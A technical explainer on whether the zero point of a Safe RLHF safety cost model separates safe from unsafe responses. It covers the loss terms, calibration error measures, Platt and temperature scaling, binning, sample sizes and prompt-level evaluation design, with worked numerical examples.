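# Testing whether the sign of a safety cost model matches held-out judgments of unsafe responses

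## What a safety cost model is and what its zero means

A safety cost model is a learned model that takes a prompt and a language model's response and returns a score for how harmful the response is, with higher scores meaning more harm. Developers use these models when they train chatbots, and they usually count a score above zero as unsafe and a score below zero as safe.

The approach grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for fine-tuning language models. RLHF usually starts with preference comparisons, in which an annotator picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers then train a reward model, typically a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, to score the preferred responses higher. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot, called the *policy*, to produce responses with high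 reward.

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

$$P(\text{first preferred to second}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible.

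A comparison can show that one set of instructions for shoplifting is worse than another, but not that either is unsafe. For that, developers need a safety label, an absolute judgment that a single response is safe or unsafe. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a cost model on comparisons and labels together, and the convention about zero comes from their method.

### How annotators decide what is unsafe

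The labelling method came from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset from a sister project at Peking University. Annotators first checked each question and its answer, as a pair, against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, privacy violation, financial crime, self-harm and child abuse. They labelled the pair "safe" if none of the categories applied and "unsafe" otherwise. Annotators then saw several labelled responses to the same prompt and ranked them by harmlessness and, separately, by helpfulness. They had to rank every safe response as less harmful than every unsafe one.

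Because the answer is judged along with its question, a vicious question can still form a safe pair if the answer defuses it, while a bare "I agree!" to an antisemitic claim is unsafe. The guidelines also count strong subjective opinions on political topics as unsafe. Factual errors count only where they touch safety, law or morality, so an answer that mistook the events of January 6th, 2021 for a Ukrainian election was judged safe. Zero on the cost scale therefore marks the boundary between safe and unsafe under these particular guidelines, and a strongly worded remark about a politician's supporters can fall on the same side of it as instructions for a crime.

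*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents a successor dataset with its own labeling guidelines. It keeps the two-way split into harmful and harmless but has 19 categories, three levels of severity, and joint annotation by people and AI. Training a cost model on one dataset and testing it on labels from the other therefore partly tests whether the two sets of guidelines agree.

The labels are noisy, though less so than the rankings. In the larger release of BeaverTails, crowdworkers agreed on the safety label 81.68% of the time and on the harmlessness ranking 60.91% of the time. The project first used a single annotation stage, and disputes over what makes a response harmless spoiled much of the ranking data. Ji and colleagues report that splitting the task into stages raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%.

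### The two terms of the loss

Each training record for the cost model holds a prompt $x$, two responses and two labels. Write $y_w$ for the more harmful response (it "wins" the comparison on harm) and $y_l$ for the less harmful one. The label $s$ is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one, and $C(y,x)$ is the model's score. Dai and colleagues minimise this loss, averaged over the dataset:

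$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w,x)-C(y_l,x)\big)\;-\;\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(y_w,x)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l,x)\big)\Big]$$

The first part, the ranking term, is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss with harm in place of quality. It shrinks as the more harmful response's score rises above the other's. The part in brackets is the classification term, with one entry for each response. It shrinks as an unsafe response's score rises above zero or a safe response's score falls below zero.

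The classification term looks like a separate device bolted on to the first, but Dai and colleagues show that it is a Bradley-Terry comparison too. They posit a "virtual response" $y_0$ that sits exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, and they fix its score at zero. The probability that a real response $y$ is more harmful than this borderline one is then

$$P(y \text{ more harmful than } y_0) = \sigma\big(C(y,x)-0\big) = \sigma\big(C(y,x)\big)$$

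Labeling a response unsafe means judging it more harmful than the borderline response $y_0$, and labeling it safe means judging it less harmful. Nobody has to write $y_0$ or even imagine its text, because the label already records the outcome of the comparison. For the same reason, the sigmoid of the score can be read as the probability that a response is unsafe. A score of 0 corresponds to 50%, 2.2 to about 90%, and −2.2 to about 10%.

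How far to trust that reading depends on the training. If the classification term were the only term in the loss, training would be ordinary logistic regression. Suppose annotators label a certain kind of response unsafe with frequency $p$. The expected loss for that kind of response is $-p\log\sigma(C)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-C)$, and its derivative with respect to $C$ is $\sigma(C)-p$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(C)$ equals $p$. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the predicted probabilities would match the frequencies of the annotators' unsafe labels.

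Because of the ranking term, the same scores have to fit both the safety labels and the pairwise comparisons. If annotators label one response unsafe 90% of the time and another 50% of the time, the scores that fit those labels are 2.2 and 0. With those scores, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that annotators will pick the first response as more harmful in 90% of comparisons. If they pick it 99% of the time, no pair of scores fits both the labels and the comparisons, and training produces a compromise between the two.

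When one response in a pair is labeled safe and the other unsafe, the ranking and classification terms push scores in the same direction, because unsafe responses rank as more harmful. When both responses have the same label, the terms can conflict. If both are labeled safe, the ranking term pushes the more harmful response's score up while the classification term pushes it down. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the ranking term can push a safe response's score above zero.

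Dai and colleagues also added a penalty on the squared score, with a coefficient of zero in their first round of training and 0.01 in the next two. This penalty pulls every score towards zero, and so pulls every implied probability towards 50%.

### Why comparisons alone leave zero arbitrary

Suppose a prompt asks how to steal from a grocery store. Response A refuses, response B describes in general terms how shops catch thieves, and response C gives a step-by-step plan. Annotators label A and B safe and C unsafe, and they rank C as the most harmful and A as the least. A cost model scores the responses −3, −1 and 2, and then someone adds 5 to every score.

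| | Original scores | After adding 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of A, B, C | −3, −1, 2 | 2, 4, 7 |
| Gaps (B−A, C−B, C−A) | 2, 3, 5 | 2, 3, 5 |
| Ranking loss, summed over the three pairs | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Classification loss, each label counted once | 0.49 | 6.15 |
| Responses on the wrong side of zero | none | A and B |

Every comparison comes out as before, so the ranking loss does not change. Training on the ranking term alone therefore does not determine which of the two sets of scores the model learns. Only the classification term changes, because a refusal now counts as unsafe.

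The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that adding one constant to all of a reward model's scores leaves every preference probability unchanged, which is harmless for reward models. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), the estimated scores approach the true reward as comparisons accumulate, but only up to an additive constant, so more data does not determine that constant.

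Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so the data constrain only differences within a prompt, and a cost model's zero level is arbitrary for each prompt separately, as Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*. A developer could correct a single global offset with a handful of labelled responses, but that would not correct offsets that differ by prompt. In the later conference version of *Safe RLHF* (2024), Dai, Pan and colleagues tried a cost model without the classification term, and the scores of safe and unsafe responses overlapped so heavily that no threshold could separate them. Offsets that vary by prompt are one plausible cause, though a model that ranks poorly would show the same overlap.

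A penalty on squared scores selects a single offset by favouring scores centred on zero, regardless of whether the responses are safe. A ranking-only model with such a penalty would therefore tend to score some responses to a harmless prompt above zero even if all of them were safe.

Some theoretical work still assumes that a cost model's zero will separate safe from unsafe responses without being fitted to do so. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes fitting a cost model to comparisons alone and then, for simplicity, sets the safety threshold at 0. This causes no problem in the mathematics, which assumes a true cost function with a meaningful zero, but it does for anyone who fits the cost model as described, because the comparisons contain no information about where that zero lies.

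### What training does with the zero

Safe RLHF treats helpfulness as the goal and safety as a limit. Dai and colleagues first write the limit for every single response: maximise expected reward, subject to a cost of at most zero for anything the policy might produce. Reinforcement learning cannot guarantee that for all possible responses, so they replace it with a limit on the average:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(y,x)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(y,x)\big]+d\le 0$$

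Here $R$ is the helpfulness reward, $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, and the averages run over prompts and the policy's own responses. The constant $d$ sets the limit on average cost, which must stay at or below $-d$. To enforce this limit, the algorithm subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and adjusts the multiplier λ during training. λ grows while average cost exceeds the limit, which gives harm more weight relative to helpfulness, and shrinks once average cost falls below it.

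A misplaced zero affects training through the multiplier λ. For any fixed λ, adding a constant to all costs does not change which responses the policy should favour, since every policy's total moves by the same amount. But λ is adjusted according to the average cost, which the constant does shift. Suppose the limit is zero and all scores are 2 points too low. A policy whose average cost should be +1 then scores −1, so λ shrinks and training puts more weight on helpfulness while the policy is still over the limit. If all scores are 2 points too high, a policy that should average −1 scores +1. λ then keeps growing, and the policy gives up useful answers even though it is already within the limit.

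Only the average offset affects λ. If the cost model scores one topic 2 points too high and an equally common topic 2 points too low, the errors cancel in the average and λ is updated correctly, even though many individual signs are wrong. Successful training is therefore weak evidence that the sign of any given score is right.

The average also depends on the size of the scores, not just their signs. Nine responses at −1 and one at +8 meet a limit of zero, while nine at −1 and one at +10 break it, though one response in ten is unsafe in both cases. Pandit and colleagues object that a limit on the average gives no assurance about any single response, although their own method also enforces safety only on average. They train their cost model as a plain classifier on safety labels, without the comparisons. *BSO* (2026) uses no learned cost score at all. Its objective subtracts a fixed penalty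 from the reward of any response labelled unsafe, so it has no zero to misplace and relies entirely on the labels.

### Order, sign and probability

Three questions about a cost model are easy to confuse: whether it ranks responses correctly by harm, whether each score falls on the correct side of zero, and whether the sigmoid of the score matches how often such responses are unsafe. The three shoplifting responses, with scores of −3, −1 and 2, show how the answer can be yes to one question and no to another.

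| Change to the scores | Order | Signs | Implied chance that B is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | right | right | 27% |
| Add 5 to each | right | wrong for A and B | 98% |
| Multiply each by 4 | right | right | 2% |
| Swap the scores of A and B | wrong for A and B | right | 5% |

What a cost model must get right depends on how it is used. Choosing the less harmful of two responses to a prompt only requires the model to rank them correctly. Blocking every response that scores above zero requires the sign of the score to be correct. A developer who wants to block any response with more than a 10% chance of being unsafe can set the cut-off at −2.2 only if the sigmoid of the score gives an accurate probability.

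Well-calibrated probabilities do not guarantee useful signs either. In the first release of BeaverTails, annotators labelled 57.32% of the question-answer pairs unsafe. A cost model that gave every pair a score of about 0.3, which the sigmoid converts to a 57% probability of being unsafe, would match that frequency almost exactly but would classify every response as unsafe.

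## How to measure agreement at zero

To test a cost model's zero point, an evaluator needs responses that were not used to train the model, each with a safety label. The evaluator can then count how often the sign of the score matches the label, and check whether the sigmoid of the score matches how often responses with similar scores are unsafe.

### Counting right and wrong signs

In an invented test set of 1,000 responses, the cost model's scores fall into four groups. For simplicity, every response in a group has the same score.

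| Predicted probability of "unsafe" | Score | Responses | Labelled unsafe | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −2.94 | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| 38% | −0.49 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 62% | 0.49 | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 300 | 270 | 90% |

The model classifies the 62% and 95% groups as unsafe because their scores are above zero. Of those 400 responses, annotators labelled 300 unsafe (true positives, TP) and 100 safe (false positives, FP). Of the 600 responses below zero, they labelled 20 unsafe (false negatives, FN) and 580 safe (true negatives, TN). The table below shows four measures calculated from these counts. Its last column gives the values for a higher cut-off that classifies only the 95% group as unsafe.

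| Measure | Formula | Cut at zero | Cut above the 62% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign accuracy | (TP + TN) / all responses | 88% | 92% |
| Unsafe recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 94% | 84% |
| False alarm rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 15% | 4% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 75% | 90% |

Sign accuracy means little without the other measures. A model that scored every response below zero would reach 68% sign accuracy on this test set and catch no unsafe responses. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are unsafe, and it falls as unsafe responses become rarer, even if recall and the false alarm rate stay the same.

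The higher cut-off removes 70 false alarms and adds 30 missed unsafe responses. That is an improvement if the two mistakes are equally bad, and sign accuracy weights them equally. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives the general rule for a calibrated model, which is to flag a case when its probability exceeds the weight of a false alarm divided by the combined weight of a false alarm and a miss. Equal weights give a threshold of 50%, which is a score of zero. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 20%, and a developer should flag the 62% group after all, because 30% of its responses are unsafe.

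Medical researchers use a single measure that includes these costs. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, work with standardised net benefit. In the terms used here, with $R$ for the probability threshold and $\pi$ for the base rate, it is

$$\text{recall}-\frac{R}{1-R}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\text{false alarm rate}$$

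Raising the cut-off in the example increases net benefit from 0.63 to 0.75 when $R$ is 50%, but lowers it from 0.86 to 0.82 when $R$ is 20%.

Mishra and colleagues also prove that, among all rescalings of a score that keep its order, net benefit is highest if and only if the score is calibrated at the threshold. So if both kinds of error count equally, a cost model's zero is misplaced unless responses scoring about zero are unsafe half the time. If responses just above zero are unsafe less than half the time, reclassifying them as safe corrects more signs than it makes wrong. In the example, they are unsafe only 30% of the time, so the model's zero is too low on its scale.

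A model can rank cases well and still have this problem. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe two models of heart disease risk that other researchers tested on 2 million British patients. The models ranked patients almost equally well, with areas under the curve of 0.771 and 0.776. (The area under the curve is the chance that a patient who develops the disease gets a higher risk score than one who does not.) But the model with the higher area overestimated risk. At the usual 20% threshold, it selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the other selected 110.

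### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

A reliability diagram shows where on the scale the predicted probabilities are inaccurate. The evaluator sorts responses into bins by predicted probability and plots the share of unsafe responses in each bin against the average prediction. The model is well calibrated where points fall on the diagonal and overestimates harm where they fall below it, as in all four groups of the example.

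Silva Filho and colleagues trace the idea to weather forecasting. A table from 1920 grouped 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. It rained on 8 of the 15 occasions when forecasters had given a chance of 40–49%. In a modern diagram, each point should sit at the bin's average prediction, because plotting it at the bin's centre can make a calibrated model look wrong by up to half a bin's width. Evaluators should also print the number of responses in each bin, since a standard diagram shows a bin of 5 responses as prominently as a bin of 500.

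Expected calibration error condenses the diagram into one number. Let bin $m$ hold $n_m$ of the $N$ responses, with average predicted probability $\bar p_m$ and observed unsafe frequency $\bar y_m$. Then

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{unsafe}}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\bar y_m-\bar p_m\big|$$

For the four groups this is 0.5 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.28 + 0.1 × 0.32 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.09.

The ECE of 9 percentage points understates the error near zero. The two bins beside zero have gaps of 28 and 32 points, an average of 30, but they hold only 200 of the 1,000 responses. The other 800 have scores far from zero and fall in bins with gaps of 3 or 5 points, which lowers the overall average. An evaluator who cares about the sign should therefore report the gaps in the two bins beside zero as well as the ECE. The maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin, comes from a bin beside zero here,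 but in other data it could come from a bin far from zero, or from one with so few responses that the gap is mostly chance.

ECE limits how far the sign can be improved. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) shows that acting directly on predicted probabilities adds at most the ECE to the loss of the best rule based on those probabilities. With a 50% threshold, each mistake counts as a loss of 0.5, so no rule that uses only the cost score can beat sign accuracy at zero by more than twice the ECE, or 18 percentage points in the example. The better cut-off actually gains 4 points.

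### Two quantities called ECE

Many papers calculate ECE on a different probability. They take the model's confidence, which is its probability for whichever class it predicts, and compare that with how often the prediction is correct. If the probability of "unsafe" is $p$, the confidence is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$:

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{confidence}}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{average confidence}_m\big|$$

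In the example, the 5% and 95% groups both have a confidence of 95%, so they share a bin. Of their 800 responses, 490 + 270 = 760 have the right sign, which is exactly 95%. The 38% and 62% groups both have a confidence of 62%. Of their 200 responses, 90 + 30 = 120 have the right sign, which is 60%. ECE on confidence is therefore 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004, compared with 0.09 for ECE on "unsafe".

The errors cancel because the model overestimates harm on both sides of zero. Above zero, this makes the model overconfident, since its probability of "unsafe" is too high. Below zero, it makes the model underconfident, since its probability of "safe" is too low. A bin that mixes responses from both sides averages out these errors. Adding a constant to every score produces this pattern, so ECE on confidence is least reliable for the error that matters most at zero. It also lacks the guarantee described above,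 since twice 0.004 is only 0.8 percentage points, while moving the cut-off gains 4.

According to *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022), researchers first proposed ECE for two-class problems, using the probability of one fixed class, and later changed it to use confidence so that it would work with many classes. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) popularized the confidence version in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (2021) treats the two versions as separate notions of calibration, and Silva Filho and colleagues point out that they differ even with two classes.

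In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measure the calibration of nine guard models using expected calibration error (ECE) on confidence. A low ECE would not establish that a model's threshold is in the right place.

Some ECE figures for reward models don't test the zero threshold at all. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) computes ECE on pairs of responses, with the two responses as the classes and the model's probability for the one it prefers as the confidence. That probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so a cost model could have a perfect ECE even if it scored every safe response above zero.

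### Recalibration with a slope and an intercept

If the zero is misplaced, a developer can often correct it without retraining the cost model. Logistic recalibration, which Mishra and colleagues credit to the statistician David Cox in 1958, fits two numbers to held-out labels:

$$\hat p=\sigma(a\,C+b),\qquad a>0$$

Here $C$ is the original cost score, $a$ is the slope and $b$ is the intercept. In this method, known as Platt scaling, the developer keeps the cost model fixed and picks the $a$ and $b$ that make the observed labels most probable. This is ordinary logistic regression with one input. The recalibrated score $aC+b$ is zero at $C=-b/a$, which becomes the new cut-off on the original scale.

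For the 1,000 responses in the example, the best fit has a slope of 1.11 and an intercept of −1.21. This moves the cut-off to an old score of 1.09, between the 62% and 95% groups.

| Original probability | Observed frequency | After recalibration | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| 38% | 10% | 15% | 38% |
| 62% | 30% | 34% | 62% |
| 95% | 90% | 89% | 95% |

Recalibration raises sign accuracy to 92% and lowers ECE on "unsafe" from 0.09 to 0.017. These results are somewhat optimistic because they were measured on the same responses used to set $a$ and $b$, so a developer should check them on another set.

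Temperature scaling, a simpler method, divides every score by one positive number $T$, the temperature. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) describes this as the special case of logistic scaling with $a=1/T$ and $b=0$. Because dividing by a positive number cannot change a score's sign, temperature scaling can make probabilities more or less extreme but leaves sign accuracy, recall, precision and the false alarm rate unchanged at a threshold of zero. An intercept, however, can move scores across zero, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes as shifting the decision boundary.

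In the example, the best temperature is 1.01, which changes almost nothing. Without an intercept, the fit depends only on how confident the model is and whether it is right, and by that standard the model is already well calibrated. A developer who tried only temperature scaling and checked it with ECE on confidence would conclude that the model needed no correction.

Experiments with other classifiers differ on how often an intercept is needed. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) reports that temperature scaling often left systematic bias in the predicted probabilities, and adds an offset for each class. With two classes, this is Platt scaling. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling did as well as methods with offsets on most of their image and text datasets. On a two-class set of movie reviews, both approaches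 lowered ECE from 6.63% to 1.84%. But they measured ECE on confidence, which can miss a shared offset. They also trained their classifiers without a ranking term, so the case for fitting an intercept is stronger for a cost model.

The slope and intercept also help diagnose errors in the predictions. Van Calster and colleagues give target values of 1 for the slope and 0 for the intercept. A slope below 1 means predictions are too extreme, and a negative intercept means they are too high overall. Other researchers tested a model of coronary artery disease on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck and found an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63, so its predictions were both too high overall and too extreme. Van Calster and colleagues warn that good values of both numbers do not guarantee a good reliability curve.

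Fitting $a$ and $b$ doesn't guarantee calibration either. Rossellini and colleagues construct a case in which Platt scaling leaves calibration error even with unlimited data, because no curve of the form $\sigma(aC+b)$ passes through the true frequencies. Isotonic regression avoids this problem by fitting a rising step function whose shape isn't fixed in advance. It would reproduce the example's four observed frequencies exactly. But with few labels, this flexibility lets some of the steps follow noise.

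Another option is to keep the simple curve but fit it most closely near the decision threshold. Mishra and colleagues do this by giving more weight to cases whose observed risk is near the threshold. Cases farther away then contribute less, which makes the estimates of $a$ and $b$ noisier, so they advise reporting the average weight as an effective share of the sample. *Calibrating Where It Matters* (2024) applies a similar idea to temperature scaling, fitting $T$ only on images with a predicted chance of malignancy below 50%. This can improve the probabilities used for a low threshold, but it still cannot move a prediction across 50%.

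All these methods apply one correction to every score, so they cannot remove offsets that differ by topic or by prompt. One can fit a separate intercept for each broad topic that has enough labels, but not for every prompt, because users will send prompts without labels.

### How bins distort the estimate

The example's scores take only four values, but a real cost model gives nearly every response a different score, so an evaluator has to choose how to bin them. This choice affects ECE in two opposite ways.

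Wide bins make ECE too low, because errors inside a bin cancel. Suppose responses with predicted probabilities of 48% are unsafe 52% of the time, and an equal number with predictions of 52% are unsafe 48% of the time. A bin holding both groups has an average prediction and an observed frequency of 50%, so its gap is zero, although the model puts most of these responses on the wrong side of 50%. Guo and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width. The middle one runs from 46.7% to 53.3%, so it includes scores on both sides of zero, which corresponds to 50%. An even number of equal-width bins, such as ten, puts an edge at 50%. Bins with equal numbers of responses can also straddle zero, unless the evaluator forces an edge there.

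Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, with unlimited data, binning can make a model's calibration error look smaller than it is, but never larger. For an image classifier after Platt scaling, they measured an error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the error was at least twice that.

Narrow bins make ECE too high because the observed frequency in a bin with few responses differs from the true one by chance, and the formula counts that difference as error. For a perfectly calibrated model with predictions spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average ECE on 1,000 responses is about 0.03 with 10 bins and about 0.10 with 100. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that tests based on this simple estimate reject well-calibrated models too often.

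One remedy is to subtract the error expected from chance. For squared calibration error, Kumar and colleagues use an estimator that weather researchers had developed:

$$\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{N}\left[(\bar p_m-\bar y_m)^2-\frac{\bar y_m(1-\bar y_m)}{n_m-1}\right]$$

The subtracted part estimates how much the observed frequency varies by chance. In the four-group example, subtracting it lowers the square root of the result only from 0.139 to 0.137, because even the smallest group has 100 responses. The correction matters more with many bins. Kumar and colleagues show that the number of labels needed for an accurate estimate grows in proportion to the square root of the number of bins if the correction is used, and to the number of bins otherwise. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives intervals for squared calibration error from a similar debiased estimate.

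*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) proposes choosing the number of bins so that the observed frequency still rises from each bin to the next. This makes sense for cost scores, where a higher score should mean more unsafe labels. However, if there were a real reversal near zero, the method would use wider bins, which might hide it.

A simulation can show how much of a measured ECE is due to chance. The evaluator keeps the model's predictions, draws new labels at random using the predicted probabilities, and recalculates ECE. Repeating this many times gives the range of ECE values that a perfectly calibrated model would produce. In the example, the average would be about 0.015, well below the observed 0.09.

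No estimator removes the difficulty completely. Rossellini and colleagues prove that if a method guarantees low ECE whatever the data look like, its output must be mostly limited to a finite set of values, as a step function's is. For continuous scores they propose Cutoff Calibration Error, which examines every interval of predicted probability and takes the largest total discrepancy:

$$\sup_{I}\;\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-p)\,\mathbf{1}\{p\in I\}\big]\Big|$$

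Here $Y$ is 1 for an unsafe label and 0 for a safe one, and $I$ is any interval between 0 and 1. In the example, the largest discrepancy is 0.09, which comes from the interval covering the whole range because the model overestimates harm everywhere. The interval covering just the two groups beside zero has a discrepancy of 0.06. The measure suits a threshold decision because it sums errors over whole ranges, such as everything above 50%, and needs no bins. However, its guarantee for finite samples is loose. With 1,000 labels, the proven margin of error at 95% confidence is 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an evaluator would use resampling instead.

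### How many labels a test needs

Sign accuracy, recall and precision are proportions, so their uncertainty is easier to calculate. For an observed proportion $\hat q$ among $n$ independent responses, the Wilson 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat q+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat q(1-\hat q)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

In the example, sign accuracy of 88% on 1,000 responses has an interval of 86% to 90%. Recall depends only on the 320 unsafe responses, so its interval is wider, from 90.5% to 95.9%. The 62% group has 30 unsafe responses in 100, with an interval of 22% to 40%, so the model clearly overestimates harm there. With 3 unsafe responses in 10, the interval would be 11% to 60%, and the overestimate would be hard to distinguish from chance.

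Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, show how misleading a small test can be. They took a model of deterioration in Covid-19 patients, assumed its predictions were exactly right, and simulated 100 tests of 100 patients each. Where the model predicted a risk of 90%, the observed curves ranged from about 60% to 100%. Where it predicted less than 5%, they ranged from 0 to about 30%.

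A common rule of thumb for calibration curves is to have at least 200 cases with the outcome and 200 without. Riley and colleagues consider such rules only a starting point, because precision also depends on how the predictions are distributed. If most of a cost model's scores are far from zero, 200 unsafe and 200 safe responses could include very few with scores near it. Riley and colleagues recommend first deciding how narrow the confidence interval has to be, then calculating the sample size from that. To estimate a frequency of unsafe responses near 50% to within 5 percentage points, an evaluator needs about 380 responses with scores near zero. Estimating a recall of 94% to within 2 percentage points takes about 540 unsafe responses. A random sample would need about 1,700 responses to include that many if 32% are unsafe, and about 27,000 if 2% are.

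### Keeping prompts together

Safety datasets often contain several responses to the same prompt, which affects the train-test split and the width of the intervals.

All responses to a prompt should go into the same part of the split, along with paraphrases and near-copies of the prompt. If a developer instead splits the dataset at random by response, one answer to a question about shoplifting could go into training with its label and another into the test set. The cost model may have learned the right offset for that question, so it would classify the held-out answer correctly even if it couldn't place zero correctly for new questions. Because comparisons leave each prompt's offset undetermined, this leak would hide the error the test is meant to detect.

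Recalibration also needs its own part of the data. Kumar and colleagues divided 50,000 validation images into 20,000 for Platt scaling, 5,000 for choosing bins and 25,000 for measuring the error. The equivalent for a cost model is one set of prompts for training, another for fitting the slope and intercept, and a third for the final test.

The cost model's signs for responses to the same prompt also tend to be right or wrong together, so these responses carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. If each prompt has $k$ responses and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the variance of the estimated sign accuracy grows by a factor of $1+(k-1)\rho$. With five responses per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2. The 1,000 responses give about as much precision as 450 independent ones, and the margin of error on sign accuracy grows from 2 points to 3.

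A bootstrap by prompt accounts for this without a formula. The evaluator draws as many prompts as the test set contains, at random with replacement, keeps all the responses to each, and recalculates every measure. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the results give an interval. *An interpretable machine learning model for MRI-based morphological classification*, a study of herniated discs, used the same technique with patients in place of prompts, and drew 2,000 resamples for its calibration curve. The interval covers only uncertainty about the test data, not how the result might change if the developer retrained the cost model, and it does not remove the upward bias of ECE.

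### Labelling more responses near zero

Labels cost money, and most labels in a random sample go to responses whose sign is already fairly clear. An evaluator can first score a large pool of unlabelled responses, then choose more of those near zero for annotation. The choice must still be random within each range of scores.

Suppose the proportions in the example hold for a much larger pool, and the evaluator labels 250 responses from each of the four groups. The margin of error for the 62% group shrinks from about 9 points to 6. But the sample no longer resembles the pool. Half of it comes from beside zero, where the model does worst, and the raw sign accuracy is only 77%. To correct this, the evaluator weights each group by its share of the pool:

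$$0.5\times 98\%+0.1\times 90\%+0.1\times 30\%+0.3\times 90\%=88\%$$

The developer needs the weights for every measure of the whole pool, including recall, precision and ECE. Without them, ECE would be 0.17 instead of 0.09. The developer also needs them to fit the slope and intercept, unless the fit is meant to favour responses near zero, as in the method of Mishra and colleagues. If individual responses have different chances of selection, each gets a weight of one divided by its chance.

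In this case, redistributing the labels does not widen the margin of error for overall sign accuracy, which is about 1.6 points, the same as if the evaluator had labelled each group in proportion to its size. The estimate of recall does become less precise. Half the unsafe responses that the model misses have scores near −3, where they make up 2% of a very large group, and the new design labels only 250 responses from that group instead of 500. With 5 unsafe responses among the 250, the interval for the group's unsafe rate runs from 0.9% to 4.6%, compared with 1.1% to 3.6% for 10 among 500. An evaluator who mainly wants to know how much harm the model misses should therefore keep a large share of the labels for responses that the model scores as clearly safe.

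## Can the ranking loss push safe responses above zero?

Pandit and colleagues miscount the labels in the loss that Dai and colleagues printed when they argue that the ranking term can push safe responses above zero. They claim that the Safe RLHF loss contains so many more comparisons than safety labels that the ranking term outweighs the classification term and gives some safe responses positive scores. If they were right, zero would fail to separate safe from unsafe responses even in the training data, however carefully annotators had labelled it. A weaker version of their concern still applies to responses whose labels annotators dispute.

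### The argument from counting

Ranking $K$ responses to a prompt produces $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, while labelling them produces $K$ labels. Five responses produce ten comparisons and five labels, so Pandit and colleagues weight the comparisons twice as heavily as the labels.

Their example has two safe responses, which can be called A and B. B ranks as the more harmful, and A's score stays fixed at −0.9. The comparison pulls B's score $C$ up, with a strength equal to the probability that the model gives to the wrong order, $\sigma(-0.9-C)$. The safe label pulls it down, with a strength equal to the probability that the model gives to "unsafe", $\sigma(C)$. The score settles where the two pulls balance:

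$$\frac{K-1}{2}\,\sigma(-0.9-C)=\sigma(C)$$

When B's score is zero, the label pulls it down with a strength of 0.50 and a single comparison pulls it up with a strength of 0.29. The comparison therefore needs about 1.7 times the label's weight to lift B above zero, and it first reaches that weight with five responses.

| Responses | Comparisons | Labels, each counted once | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
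| 2 | 1 | 2 | −1.02 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | −0.12 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | +0.12 |
| 6 | 15 | 6 | +0.31 |

Dai and colleagues collected three to six responses per prompt, so the last two rows would matter in practice if the loss counted labels this way.

### How the printed loss counts labels

Each record in the printed loss holds a pair of responses with both labels, so if a response takes part in four comparisons, its label counts four times. Five responses, each compared with every other, give ten comparisons and 20 label terms. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) gives the same loss, also with two label terms per comparison.

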